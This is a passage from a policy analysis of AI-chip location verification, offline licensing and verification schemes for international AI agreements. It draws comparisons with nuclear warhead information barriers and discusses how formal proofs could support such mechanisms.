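CSET says the timing method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to tell two neighboring data centers apart. A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles and back through fiber. CSET estimates that the method needs 39 to 500 landmarks, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026).

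CSET also considered which part of the system should sign the replies. Ordinary software is cheapest but easiest to tamper with. New hardware would be the most secure but would do nothing for chips already in use. CSET recommends firmware as a compromise.

R Street, a free-market think tank, calls this the least bad choice. It argues that a new path from the network into the GPU's protected environment would defeat that environment's purpose, and that attackers could overload the landmarks. The first objection seems overstated. The chip doesn't need its own network connection, because the host computer can pass it the challenge and return the reply, as it already does for remote attestation. The new code could be very small. But the landmarks are a weakness, because if an attack takes them offline, thousands of honest owners will fail their checks at once.

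Smuggled chips usually won't respond to location checks, so the regulator has to work out which missing responses suggest smuggling. Suppose the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tracks a million chips, and each month 1% stop responding because of faults, repairs or network changes. Investigators can't look into all 10,000 individually, but they would notice if 2,000 of them belonged to one customer and stopped responding in the same week. This works only if BIS knows who bought which chip. The committee text of the Chip Security Act allows the Commerce Department to keep a registry of this information but doesn't require it.

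### Nvidia's own tool

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States will have to use it. Customers can use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where they are.

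The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about a fifth of the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in two years. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia hasn't announced when the requirement takes effect or what happens to companies that refuse. The tool depends on signed reports, which work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's two newest generations. Epoch AI estimates that most of the chips smuggled in 2024 were older.

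### What a smuggler would do instead

A smuggler could rent out the chips instead of moving them. A Chinese company can use a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, and the GPU will pass every location check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the same point about a server in Singapore, which could be used by a US company or by an intermediary with ties to China. When Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, export controls generally allowed such rentals. The Commerce Department has since issued rules on remote access, which Nvidia says it is applying worldwide. Enforcing these rules requires checking customers' identities, which can't be determined from signal timing.

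Buyers can also evade export controls with false paperwork. If a front company buys 1,000 chips and installs them at the address it gave, they will pass the location check. The check doesn't show who owns the company, and passing it might even make the company look legitimate.

A smuggler's third option is to separate the key from the chip. The landmark can verify only that something with the chip's key answered quickly, not where the chip is. If a smuggler extracts the key from a GPU and copies it to a laptop in Singapore, the GPU can run in Shenzhen while the laptop answers. This could be worth the effort for valuable chips if the smuggler can do it cheaply thousands of times.

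In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by small physical differences between chips instead of by a stored key. They recognized the right GPU up to 100% of the time in small tests. This is weak evidence of accuracy among a million GPUs, where many more will have similar fingerprints. A smuggler might also record a fingerprint and imitate it. Researchers can test how well fingerprinting works but can't prove it, as with the classifiers that look for hidden training.

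### A license that depends on the location

Location checks can only flag a smuggled chip, which keeps working. Petrie's offline licensing is stronger because a chip stops working when its license expires. Petrie argued in 2024 that manufacturers might be able to add it to existing chips within a year through a firmware update, provided the chips have secure boot, rollback protection and protected storage. Smugglers wouldn't install the update on chips they already have, so it would mainly protect chips shipped with the new firmware.

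However, a license alone doesn't keep a chip in place. It is a small file, so a front company in Malaysia could request licenses for 5,000 chips and email the files to Shenzhen, where the chips would accept them. Licenses work much better when combined with location checks, because the regulator would renew a chip's license only after the chip had answered a nearby landmark in time.

Suppose licenses last 30 days, and a smuggler moves 5,000 chips to China the day after they pass the check. The chips can do at most 150,000 chip-days of work there, about 2% of the 7.3 million they could do over four years if they didn't need licenses. This assumes that the owner hasn't hoarded licenses and can't bypass the meter. Shorter licenses would further reduce the work smuggled chips could do, but they would also give an honest data center less time to deal with a broken connection or an attack on the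 landmarks.

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, plans a stricter bill for 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and someone would have to verify the license before the GPU could connect.

### Three statements worth proving

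The firmware for a location check has so little to do that a complete proof looks realistic. The specification needs at least three parts.

The first is that the firmware answers only as specified. If a chip signs whatever it receives, its owner could use it to forge reports. Suppose the chip uses the same key for location replies and attestation reports, and signs each report by signing its hash. An owner could write a false report saying that the chip runs approved firmware, compute the hash, and send it to the chip as a "random number". The chip would sign it, giving the owner a valid signature on the false report. To prevent this, the firmware should put a fixed label in front of every number it signs, and the proof should show that no location reply can pass for any other kind of message.

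The second is that the firmware never reveals its key. The specification has to allow signatures, which depend on the key, but require that anyone could compute the rest of the output from public information and the signatures. This would rule out firmware that sent a different bit of the key as a "status bit" in each reply, which would leak a 256-bit key in 256 replies. Showing that the firmware's timing doesn't leak the key would require a separate proof.

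The third is that no message can shut the chip down:

enabled(*s*) → enabled(next(*s*, *m*)) for every state *s* and every message *m*

Here next(*s*, *m*) is the chip's state after it processes the message. With licensing, the statement would need one exception, for a meter that has reached zero.

These proofs would stop a smuggler from stealing the key with a malformed challenge. They would also let lawful owners know what they are installing. But they would not address rented chips, front companies or keys extracted from the hardware. They also depend on a trustworthy landmark with an accurate clock. A bribed employee there could change the recorded times to make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore.

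### Is it feasible, and is it a back door?

Supporters of the Act say it would fill a gap in enforcement. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export. CNAS (2025), a defense think tank, says location checks would benefit honest owners, who could use them to prove that their chips are not in China.

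The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which includes Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster disagrees, and told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, so Foster is the only source for this. However, less than three weeks later Nvidia announced that it would require its own tracking tool for many foreign customers, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible in general. The objection that tracking is untested is fairer, because nobody has shown that a system like this works against owners who try to deceive it at scale.

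Nvidia's public objection has been to built-in controls. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or back doors. He argued that built-in controls would be a gift to hackers, and distinguished them from optional software that the owner controls. A location check needn't contain a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says the software would only confirm a chip's approximate region and would not show anyone what the chip was computing (CAIS Action Fund). This is a promise about future code, and a published proof could let customers check it.

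With offline licensing, whoever issues the licenses can stop a chip by withholding the next one. Supporters should admit that this works like a kill switch, only more slowly. A proof can show that the chip stops only when its license runs out, but not that a future US government will keep issuing licenses to a Malaysian data center during a trade dispute.

### Could a proof satisfy China?

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that American efforts to track chips were also on the agenda. Days later, a senior US official confirmed that the government was discussing software or physical changes to chips to track them better. These discussions make the regulator's question reasonable,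 though they don't show that the H20 has a back door.

The Chinese government wants to know that nothing in the chip can be used to spy or to shut the chip down. Proofs about the location firmware would address only a small part of that concern. A proof about the chip's messages would have to cover all the firmware on every processor in the GPU, and the circuits between them. Nvidia has proofs about some of its firmware but has not published one with anything close to that scope.

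Updates are another problem. If the chip accepts any update signed by Nvidia, the US government could order the company to write one with a shutdown command. The owner could refuse to install it, unless a license required the update. China would therefore also want a proof that the chip can't be updated without the owner's consent, but the US government might not want to give up the power to force updates.

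Even a perfect proof that nobody can use a chip's tracking code to spy on its owner might not change China's policy. After the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. Security may have been one reason, but China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a proof wouldn't change that. Proofs might have more influence in Malaysia or the Gulf states, where companies want Nvidia's chips and mainly need assurance about spying.

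The US government doesn't need published proofs, because it can demand Nvidia's source code as a condition of an export license and prosecute the company for lying about it. Smugglers don't have to trust the mechanism, and the government can tell foreign buyers who distrust it to accept it or go without the chips. Mistakes also matter less, because if one smuggled chip in ten evades the check, the other nine still give investigators plenty of leads. BIS can even keep some details secret to make evasion harder.

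Under a treaty, the Chinese government would have to accept the mechanism voluntarily and would want to examine every part of it, so keeping details secret would make agreement less likely. Rehman argues that the Commerce Department should have to maintain the registry of exported chips because it could later help verify a treaty. That is a good reason to start the registry early, since years of sales would be difficult to reconstruct. But it would list only chips exported from the United States or under US rules, and China would have no reason to assume that the list was complete.

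## Nuclear information barriers: instruments for two distrustful states

Nuclear arms control offers the closest precedent for a device that two hostile governments both have to trust. When a state promises to dismantle warheads, inspectors need to know that it isn't taking apart dummies and hiding the real ones. But the owner won't reveal the design, because it could help an enemy plan countermeasures or another country build a bomb. Fear of such leaks has kept states from using warhead authentication for more than fifty years, according to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018). Past treaties concentrated on missiles and bombers instead, as *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* notes.

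An information barrier would let inspectors check a warhead without seeing it. A detector measures the gamma rays or neutrons coming from a closed container, a processor compares the measurement with agreed criteria, and a green or red light shows the result. The measurement stays inside the instrument because an expert could work out much of the design from it.

The criteria can be attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or the instrument can compare the object with a template, which is a recording from a warhead the inspectors trust. Inspectors might get a trusted warhead by choosing one at random from a deployed missile, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests. A template is more specific than a set of attributes, but it is a secret that somebody has to store.

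### Certification and authentication

Arms controllers use "certification" for the process of assuring the host, which owns the warhead, that the instrument leaks no secrets, and "authentication" for the process of assuring the inspectors that its light reflects a true measurement. An instrument that always shows green leaks nothing, so it could pass certification even though it is useless to the inspectors.

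Each side has good reason to suspect hardware from the other. Alexander Glaser of Princeton University says in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who builds the instrument and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". An instrument from the inspectors could contain a hidden memory or transmitter. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours partly disassembling it with an inspector present, and stored it between uses. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), which describes these rules, warns that certification is a prime opportunity for the host to tamper.

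Both sides therefore want to be the last to examine the instrument before the measurement. Afterwards, the inspectors want to take it apart, but the host may refuse because the instrument's memory could contain secrets.

### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a way for the agency to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons. The three parties set the modest goal of accepting secret plutonium components without trying to establish that they came from warheads. *The Trilateral Initiative* was written by Shea, who had headed the IAEA's office for the project.

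The instrument they designed, the AVNG, checks three attributes. According to *Testing the AVNG*, it checks that plutonium is present, that there is more than 2 kg of it, and that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as in weapons material. Plutonium that met these criteria would pass even if it had never been in a weapon.

American scientists demonstrated a prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999. They later showed an improved instrument to a Russian delegation, which chose a sample for them to measure again. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* reports that the instrument shut down, as intended, when someone tried to breach the barrier. But *Gamma Ray Measurement Information Barriers for the FMTT Demonstration System* calls the instrument a prototype for demonstration only, and says developers still had to create components that governments could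 trust enough to certify.

A Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov built the final AVNG and demonstrated it in June 2009, seven years after the initiative ended. *AVNG System Demonstration* describes an open mode, which shows the full data from unclassified plutonium, and a secure mode, which shows only the lights. The open mode helps inspectors find accidental errors. It is weaker evidence against a cheating host, because a hidden switch could make the instrument work correctly in open mode and give false results in secure mode.

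### Britain and Norway build one together

In 2007 Britain and Norway began the first collaboration of this kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. They jointly designed an information barrier, and each built a copy. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a test in June 2009, when British "inspectors" watched Norwegian "hosts" dismantle a mock bomb that contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The inspectors used the barrier four times, and it correctly recognized the cobalt each time. However, the hosts supplied the equipment, and the participants only pretended to authenticate it.

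A later version measured the ratio of plutonium isotopes. The team tested it in 2012 on samples weighing hundreds of grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, then improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two countries, calls it a research tool and warns that it would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

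The project also did not solve what it called the initialization problem. Inspectors could follow a sealed container through the whole dismantling process, but none of their measurements could confirm that the object inside was the declared weapon. AI chips have a similar problem, since a perfect chain of signed reports is of little use if the first device in the chain was a fake.

The two countries published the design, so others could look for mistakes. In *Investigating the method of UK*, Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) reported preliminary evidence of problems in how the algorithm analyzes peaks in the gamma-ray data. They also thought the algorithm's designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. A proof that the software follows the published algorithm would not have revealed either problem, because both are in the algorithm.

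### An Apple IIe as a nuclear inspector

Most earlier barriers ran on fairly complex processors, and some used commercial operating systems such as Windows. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) instead uses the 6502, a processor from the 1970s with 4,237 transistors. Hobbyists have photographed it and reconstructed the whole circuit. Such a slow chip leaves little room for hidden functions. Nobody in the 1970s had a motive to tamper with it, since they could not have known that it would one day be used to inspect warheads.

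The prototype is an Apple IIe home computer with two added circuit boards, a standard gamma-ray detector and about 4,000 bytes of software. It sorts 262,144 detected gamma rays by energy and groups them into 12 broad bins. It then compares the count *M*<sub>*i*</sub> in each bin with the template's count *T*<sub>*i*</sub>:

χ² = Σ (*M*<sub>*i*</sub> − *T*<sub>*i*</sub>)² / *T*<sub>*i*</sub>

If a bin contains 1,100 counts where the template has 1,000, it adds 100² / 1,000 = 10 to the total. The object passes if the total is below a set limit. Kütt and Glaser used a limit of 100 in their tests but would let negotiators choose it. A measurement takes two to three minutes.

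Kütt and Glaser made 150 measurements of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little cesium added, and the prototype clearly distinguished the two. They did not test it on plutonium. They have also yet to show that a particular 6502 is genuine, since a forger could put a modern chip in an old package. At the density of an Nvidia H100, a chip the size of the 6502 could hold more than 1.6 billion transistors. They plan to check for such a substitution with high-resolution X-ray microscopy, or to establish where and when the parts were made.

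The same approach would work for only part of a chip mechanism. A slow processor could check a license once a month, even if each check took several minutes. But the processor would have to be a separate chip, and a cheater could attack the wires between it and the accelerator. The accelerator would still be a new chip, whose makers know why someone might tamper with it.

### Choosing which machine to take apart

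*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes a procedure in which neither side has to give up the final inspection of the instrument. The two sides design the instrument together, and the host certifies several copies. The inspectors randomly choose one copy for the measurement, which both sides test together beforehand, and one or more others to take home and dismantle. The host can agree to this because the copies that leave the country have never been near a warhead.

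Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspectors use one and dismantle three. If dismantling always reveals an alteration, the host's chances are as follows:

| Copies the host alters | Inspectors use an altered copy and find nothing | Inspectors find an altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 71% |
| 5 | 6% | 92% |

The host's best chance of success is therefore about one in eight, and trying for it carries a more than even chance of getting caught. Random selection protects less well against altered accelerators, because every chip that the inspectors don't dismantle goes into use. With one altered chip in ten, the cheater would succeed 70% of the time instead of 10%.

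The calculation also assumes that the host does not alter the chosen copy while it is in the host's building awaiting measurement. MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practical details are poorly understood. They also knew of no comprehensive study of which tests a host would allow on site.

### Comparing warheads without a computer

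In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which no computer handles the secret. It is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof. A beam of neutrons passes through the object to an array of detectors. Before the inspection, the host secretly gives each detector a starting count. If a real warhead would let *T* neutrons through to a particular detector, the host sets that detector to *N* − *T*, where *N* is a number agreed for all of them. If the inspected object lets *M* neutrons through, the final count is

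*N* − *T* + *M*

which is *N* when the object matches a real warhead. Take *N* = 1,000. A detector behind a dense part of the warhead might start at 800 and receive 200 neutrons, while another starts at 400 and receives 600. Both end at about 1,000, so the inspectors see a uniform image that doesn't reveal the shape of the warhead. If a dummy lets 350 neutrons through instead of 200, the first detector ends at 1,150. Random variation in the final count is only about √1,000 ≈ 32, so the difference stands out. The starting counts have to vary randomly too, or the amount of variation would give away *T*.

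The host could try to cheat by choosing starting counts that suit a dummy. To prevent this, the inspectors also measure a warhead they trust and decide at random which set of detectors goes with which object. A host who prepares one set for the warhead and another for the dummy has a 50% chance of getting caught in each round. After five rounds, the chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated the idea with detectors in which neutrons produce visible bubbles, so counting them requires no electronics. The method still depends on a trusted warhead for comparison. It also protects the secret only if the host makes no mistakes. If someone places a real warhead slightly off center, *M* and *T* no longer match, and the differences could reveal part of its outline.

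Other researchers hide the design by placing extra material in the beam. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system*, the host puts a filter of unknown composition next to the object, so the inspectors measure only the combination. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) used such filters with analog electronics and distinguished highly enriched uranium from a depleted-uranium dummy. It argues that nobody can yet fully inspect modern digital chips, whose parts are less than a thousandth of a millimeter across. The same limitation applies to any processor that checks AI rules. AI has no equivalent of the neutron beam, because the secret is a computation and not an object. The mathematical proofs of training described earlier also avoid trusted hardware, but they take far too much computation for large models.

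### Formal verification of the barriers

Researchers have proposed formal verification for these instruments and tried it on example code. The British and Norwegian team wrote its software in both assembly code and Ada to see which version would be easier to authenticate. *Software Development and Authentication for Arms Control Information Barriers* (Evans, 2015) describes how formal methods could help check such software, and cites SPARK, the provable subset of Ada that Nvidia uses. *Formal Methods for Provably Secure Software & Firmware* (Peterson, 2024) reports that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which still saw a gap in this area, had surveyed the available tools and was testing some of them on code typical of radiation detectors. None of these accounts reports a complete proof for an instrument that has measured plutonium.

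Certification and authentication would make good specifications. Let *d* and *d*′ be any two measurements, and let "out" be everything that leaves the instrument. Certification requires that

light(*d*) = light(*d*′) → out(*d*) = out(*d*′)

so that nobody outside learns more than the color of the light. Authentication requires that

light(*d*) = green ↔ *d* meets the agreed criteria

where the double arrow means "exactly when".

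Peterson notes that the methods that give the most confidence usually take the most time and effort, but AI has since changed this. Kütt and Glaser's software is 4,000 bytes, or roughly 2,000 instructions, and would need about 66,000 lines of proof at the ratio reported for Claude's work on open-source libraries. The proof would take little time and effort, but it would apply only if the processor is a genuine 6502 and the detector's counts are real.

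### Why no treaty uses one

The immediate causes were political. By November 2001, Russia and the United States were close to a model verification agreement. According to Shea, a separate plutonium agreement in 2000 had already drawn some attention and momentum away from the initiative. The new Bush and Putin administrations were less supportive than their predecessors, and in 2002 the parties declared the project a success and closed it. The British and Norwegian barrier was a research project and was not tied to a treaty.

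The technical disagreement is harder to settle. The Trilateral Initiative's working group found "no technical problem" that would keep the IAEA from monitoring the plutonium. But Kütt and Glaser write that in thirty years no instrument has been one that the host would allow near secret objects and whose results the inspectors would trust with high confidence. The working group was probably right that existing detectors could check its modest attributes without revealing secrets. But measuring plutonium correctly doesn't show that the instrument can be trusted, and the group's demonstrations did not settle that question. Better technology would not have saved the Trilateral Initiative, but a treaty on the warheads themselves would still have to solve authentication and the initialization problem.

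### What makes accelerators harder

An H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors as a 6502. A warhead treaty might need a few dozen measuring instruments, each used for minutes at a time, while an AI treaty might cover hundreds of thousands of accelerators running day and night. The instrument's whole design can also be public, because the secret is in the warhead, but an accelerator's design is a trade secret and it holds secret model weights and data.

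Information barriers also answer only a few fixed questions, while flexHEG is supposed to accept new rules after installation. This matters because several yes-or-no answers together can reveal much more than one. If a rival may ask whether a training run took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and then choose a new threshold after each answer, ten answers can narrow the possible range to about a thousandth of its original size. Each answer on its own would satisfy the certification statement, so the chip's specification would also have to limit how many questions a rival can ask about the same run.

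## Plans for verifying an international agreement on AI

No treaty has ever relied on an information barrier, so planners of AI agreements have reason to doubt that rival states would let an agreement depend on a single trusted instrument. Most of their plans combine chips, separate sensors, inspectors and spies.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which might catch a violation by itself. One uses security features inside the AI chips to record and sign what the chips do. Two use devices outside the chips. Network taps copy some of the data passing between chips, and sensors measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

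Together, the layers have to establish four things: the work a state declares happened as declared, that work complies with the rules, the declared chips did no other large job, and the state has no large stock of hidden chips. A cheater has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check catches it.

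### What is ready and what is not

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors could start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI. They rated a registry of chips and their owners as highly feasible within a year. They estimated that chips that could securely report their own location were at least two years away, and that most of the other mechanisms they surveyed needed years of research. Access can often replace technology, they point out, because a state that lets inspectors into its data centers can rely less on its chips for verification.

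Those two years have passed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026, and chips whose reports could be trusted despite attacks by a hostile state still required research.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspection, cloud companies' billing records, rough monitoring of power use, export controls |
| Near term | Chip registry, location checks in software, identity checks on cloud customers |
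| Needs research | Operation counts on the chip, proofs of training, flexHEG, attestation that withstands a state, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Several governments signing off on each training run, networking limits inside the chip |

Operation counts, proofs of training and off-switches would help a treaty most, but all three need research. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for developing on-chip mechanisms and another 4 years for deploying them widely. Like Petrie and Aarne's timeline for building flexHEG into chips, this points to the first half of the 2030s. By then, more countries may make advanced chips, which would make it harder to insist on such features.

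Harack, Trager and colleagues sound more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They conclude that states can verify many agreements without speculative technology. However, the agreements they consider verifiable today are mostly about matters such as sharing knowledge of AI risks or pooling resources for a joint project. They say that rules on what data centers compute can't be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only "limited" verification for AI-enabled weapons.

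They are optimistic about data centers because they think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months. Such devices can be simple enough to make in older factories while both sides watch. A new on-chip mechanism would take years and be much harder to inspect. Baker and colleagues agree that data centers could add outside devices to existing chips. But they list an unsolved problem, which is how to tell from a network tap's recordings whether a cluster did only what its owner declared. Several months may therefore be enough to build the tap but not the software that interprets its recordings.

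### One rule, followed through the layers

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a state declares a data center with 100,000 H100s that it says only runs finished models. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, a forbidden run takes

10<sup>26</sup> / (100,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds

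or 29 days. That is about 8% of the center's capacity over a year, so inspectors have to account for more than 92% of its chip-hours. If the state could spread the run across ten such centers, each would have to hide only 0.8%.

| Layer | What it shows about the rule | Where a proof would help | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and inspections | The most the center could compute | Hardly anywhere | Sales records, for a rough total |
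| On-chip reports | What each chip ran | Firmware that writes and signs the reports | Taps, sensors and repeated jobs |
| Network taps and limits | Whether chips exchange data as they would in training | The device's circuit and firmware | Inspectors who check the cables |
| Sensors and repeated jobs | Whether the declared work is real and explains the power used | Software that guards the owner's secrets during checks | On-chip reports |
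| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Whether anybody knows of a secret run | Nowhere | The technical layers, in part |

Counting the chips gives the total that the other layers of verification must account for. Inspectors can choose serial numbers at random and look for those chips. They can also visit the building during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

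In the on-chip layer, firmware would sign a certificate for every job, identifying the code and data and stating how much the chip computed. The owner could simply withhold the certificate for a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a protected count of its certificates. If inspectors receive 4,212 certificates from a chip whose counter stands at 4,213, they know that one is missing. An attempt to prove this firmware correct would soon raise a question of timing. If the counter goes up when a job ends, the owner can save the results, cut the power a second before the end, and leave no trace. The specification should therefore require

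job *j* has started → the counter already includes *j*

in every state the firmware can reach, including after a power cut. A proof would matter more here than anywhere else, because no other layer observes the chip's work so directly.

A network tap on a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it can keep only samples. Inspectors would also learn little from encrypted traffic unless the owner shared the keys. Scher and Thiergart think a cruder device is especially promising. It would give a group of perhaps 128 chips fast links to each other but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link would be enough for the text that models read and write, but not for the updates that chips exchange in training. A single group would take 62 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the outside link carries 10 megabytes a second, sending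 a two-terabyte set of updates to another group takes more than two days. Developers are learning to train with less communication, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a run whose computers synchronized only every 38 minutes. Compressing the updates would also help a cheater, so negotiators would have to set the link's speed limit with a wide margin.

Such a limiter has a very simple specification:

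bytes sent in second *t* ≤ 10<sup>7</sup> for every *t*

A small circuit can enforce this limit, and proving the circuit correct looks easy. Inspectors would still have to search for cables that bypass the limiter, and the data center could no longer do lawful training that needs more than 128 chips.

Harack and colleagues propose that both states build and guard a neutral data center to check declared jobs without exposing secrets. The owner's center first publishes a hash of each job's code and data, and the owner later sends the encrypted originals to the neutral center. Computers there compare the originals with the hashes, run the other state's tests, and release only the result. The tests can also stay secret.

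The owner has to trust the software that keeps the data inside. Baker and colleagues think a hypervisor with tens of thousands of lines of code could be suitable. In 2025 they considered it ambitious to formally verify such narrow designs and wanted better automated provers. AI has since provided those. The owner's guards can also watch the only outgoing cable, in case the proof rests on a false assumption.

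Power sensors can show that the chips are doing more than the declared work, but they are imprecise. If the readings leave 10% of the chip-hours unexplained, a run that needs 8% could go undetected. Baker and colleagues accept that devices outside the chips suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared work.

People may notice what the devices miss. The published lists of contributors to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini contain 287, 529 and 1,254 names. If each of 287 people has an independent 1% chance of exposing a secret run, the chance that at least one does is

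1 − 0.99<sup>287</sup> ≈ 94%

For a team of 20 it is only 18%. Teams may shrink as AI takes over more of the work, and a state can choose loyal people and watch them closely.

### Chips that nobody declared, and chips too old to report

Monitoring a declared data center won't detect a forbidden run elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

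Satellites can usually find data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, because these sites have large cooling equipment. One image classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of coolers as a hospital, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-meter container. If a state hides its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

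How much this matters depends on the limit. The proposals that set one range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. At the speed assumed above, a hidden site would reach those limits in the following times:

| Limit | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 10 months | 29 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 8 years | 10 months |

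A limit of 10<sup>27</sup> would therefore be fairly hard to break with one hidden site of 10,000 chips, though a state could link several such sites. But better algorithms achieve the same results with less computation, so the limit would have to be lowered over time, which would make violations easier to hide.

New chips are easier to control than existing ones. Only a few companies make the memory, packaging and lithography machines that advanced chips require, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data center. Any hidden stock would then age without new chips being added to it.

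Most existing chips would have no treaty mechanism. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect a census based on manufacturers' records, after which owners would send some chips back for retrofitting and inspectors would monitor the others. Replacing the chips would cost far more. Baker and colleagues put the price of four million new H100s at $120 billion. A government might also claim that some of its chips had gone missing. If those chips needed licenses, the other states could make sure they stopped working, but older chips run without licenses. If monitoring leaves too much doubt about a known site, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest cutting its power as a last resort.

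### One trusted component or several weak ones

Planners can try to make one component trustworthy enough for every state, or they can combine several overlapping ones that nobody trusts completely. A trusted chip would be more precise and more private. It could monitor its own work directly and report only that the work complied, whereas sensors give estimates and human inspectors may learn things they shouldn't. Aarne and Petrie think a mature system might let most chips go untracked, because each would enforce the rules by itself. But one flaw could undo the whole agreement. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

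One reason to overlap verification methods is that together they are more likely to catch a violation. Suppose on-chip reports, taps and sensors would each catch a forbidden run in a declared data center half the time. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 87.5%. But if inspectors and intelligence agencies would find a hidden site only 30% of the time, a cheater will build a hidden site instead. Perfect on-chip reports would raise the chance of detection in the declared data center to 100%, but the chance of finding the hidden site would still be 30%.

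The layers also do not fail independently. A state that confines a secret run to 20 loyal people weakens whistleblower programs, interviews and human intelligence at the same time. Overlapping layers still look like the only realistic strategy for this decade, because no chip that both sides trust will be widespread before the 2030s.

Planners can also combine the strategies. Harack and colleagues suggest running two technical schemes in parallel, one based on the chips' confidential computing features and the other on new network hardware. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two processors, one from each bloc, that follow the same specification. The device locks if their outputs differ, so each bloc has to trust only its own processor. If the specification left some case open, two processors that both followed it could give different outputs and lock a lawful data center. Formal verification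 would rule this out by proving that the specification allows exactly one output for each input. It would not stop a bloc from deliberately making its processor give a different output to shut down the other's chips.

### Who writes the rules and who can change them

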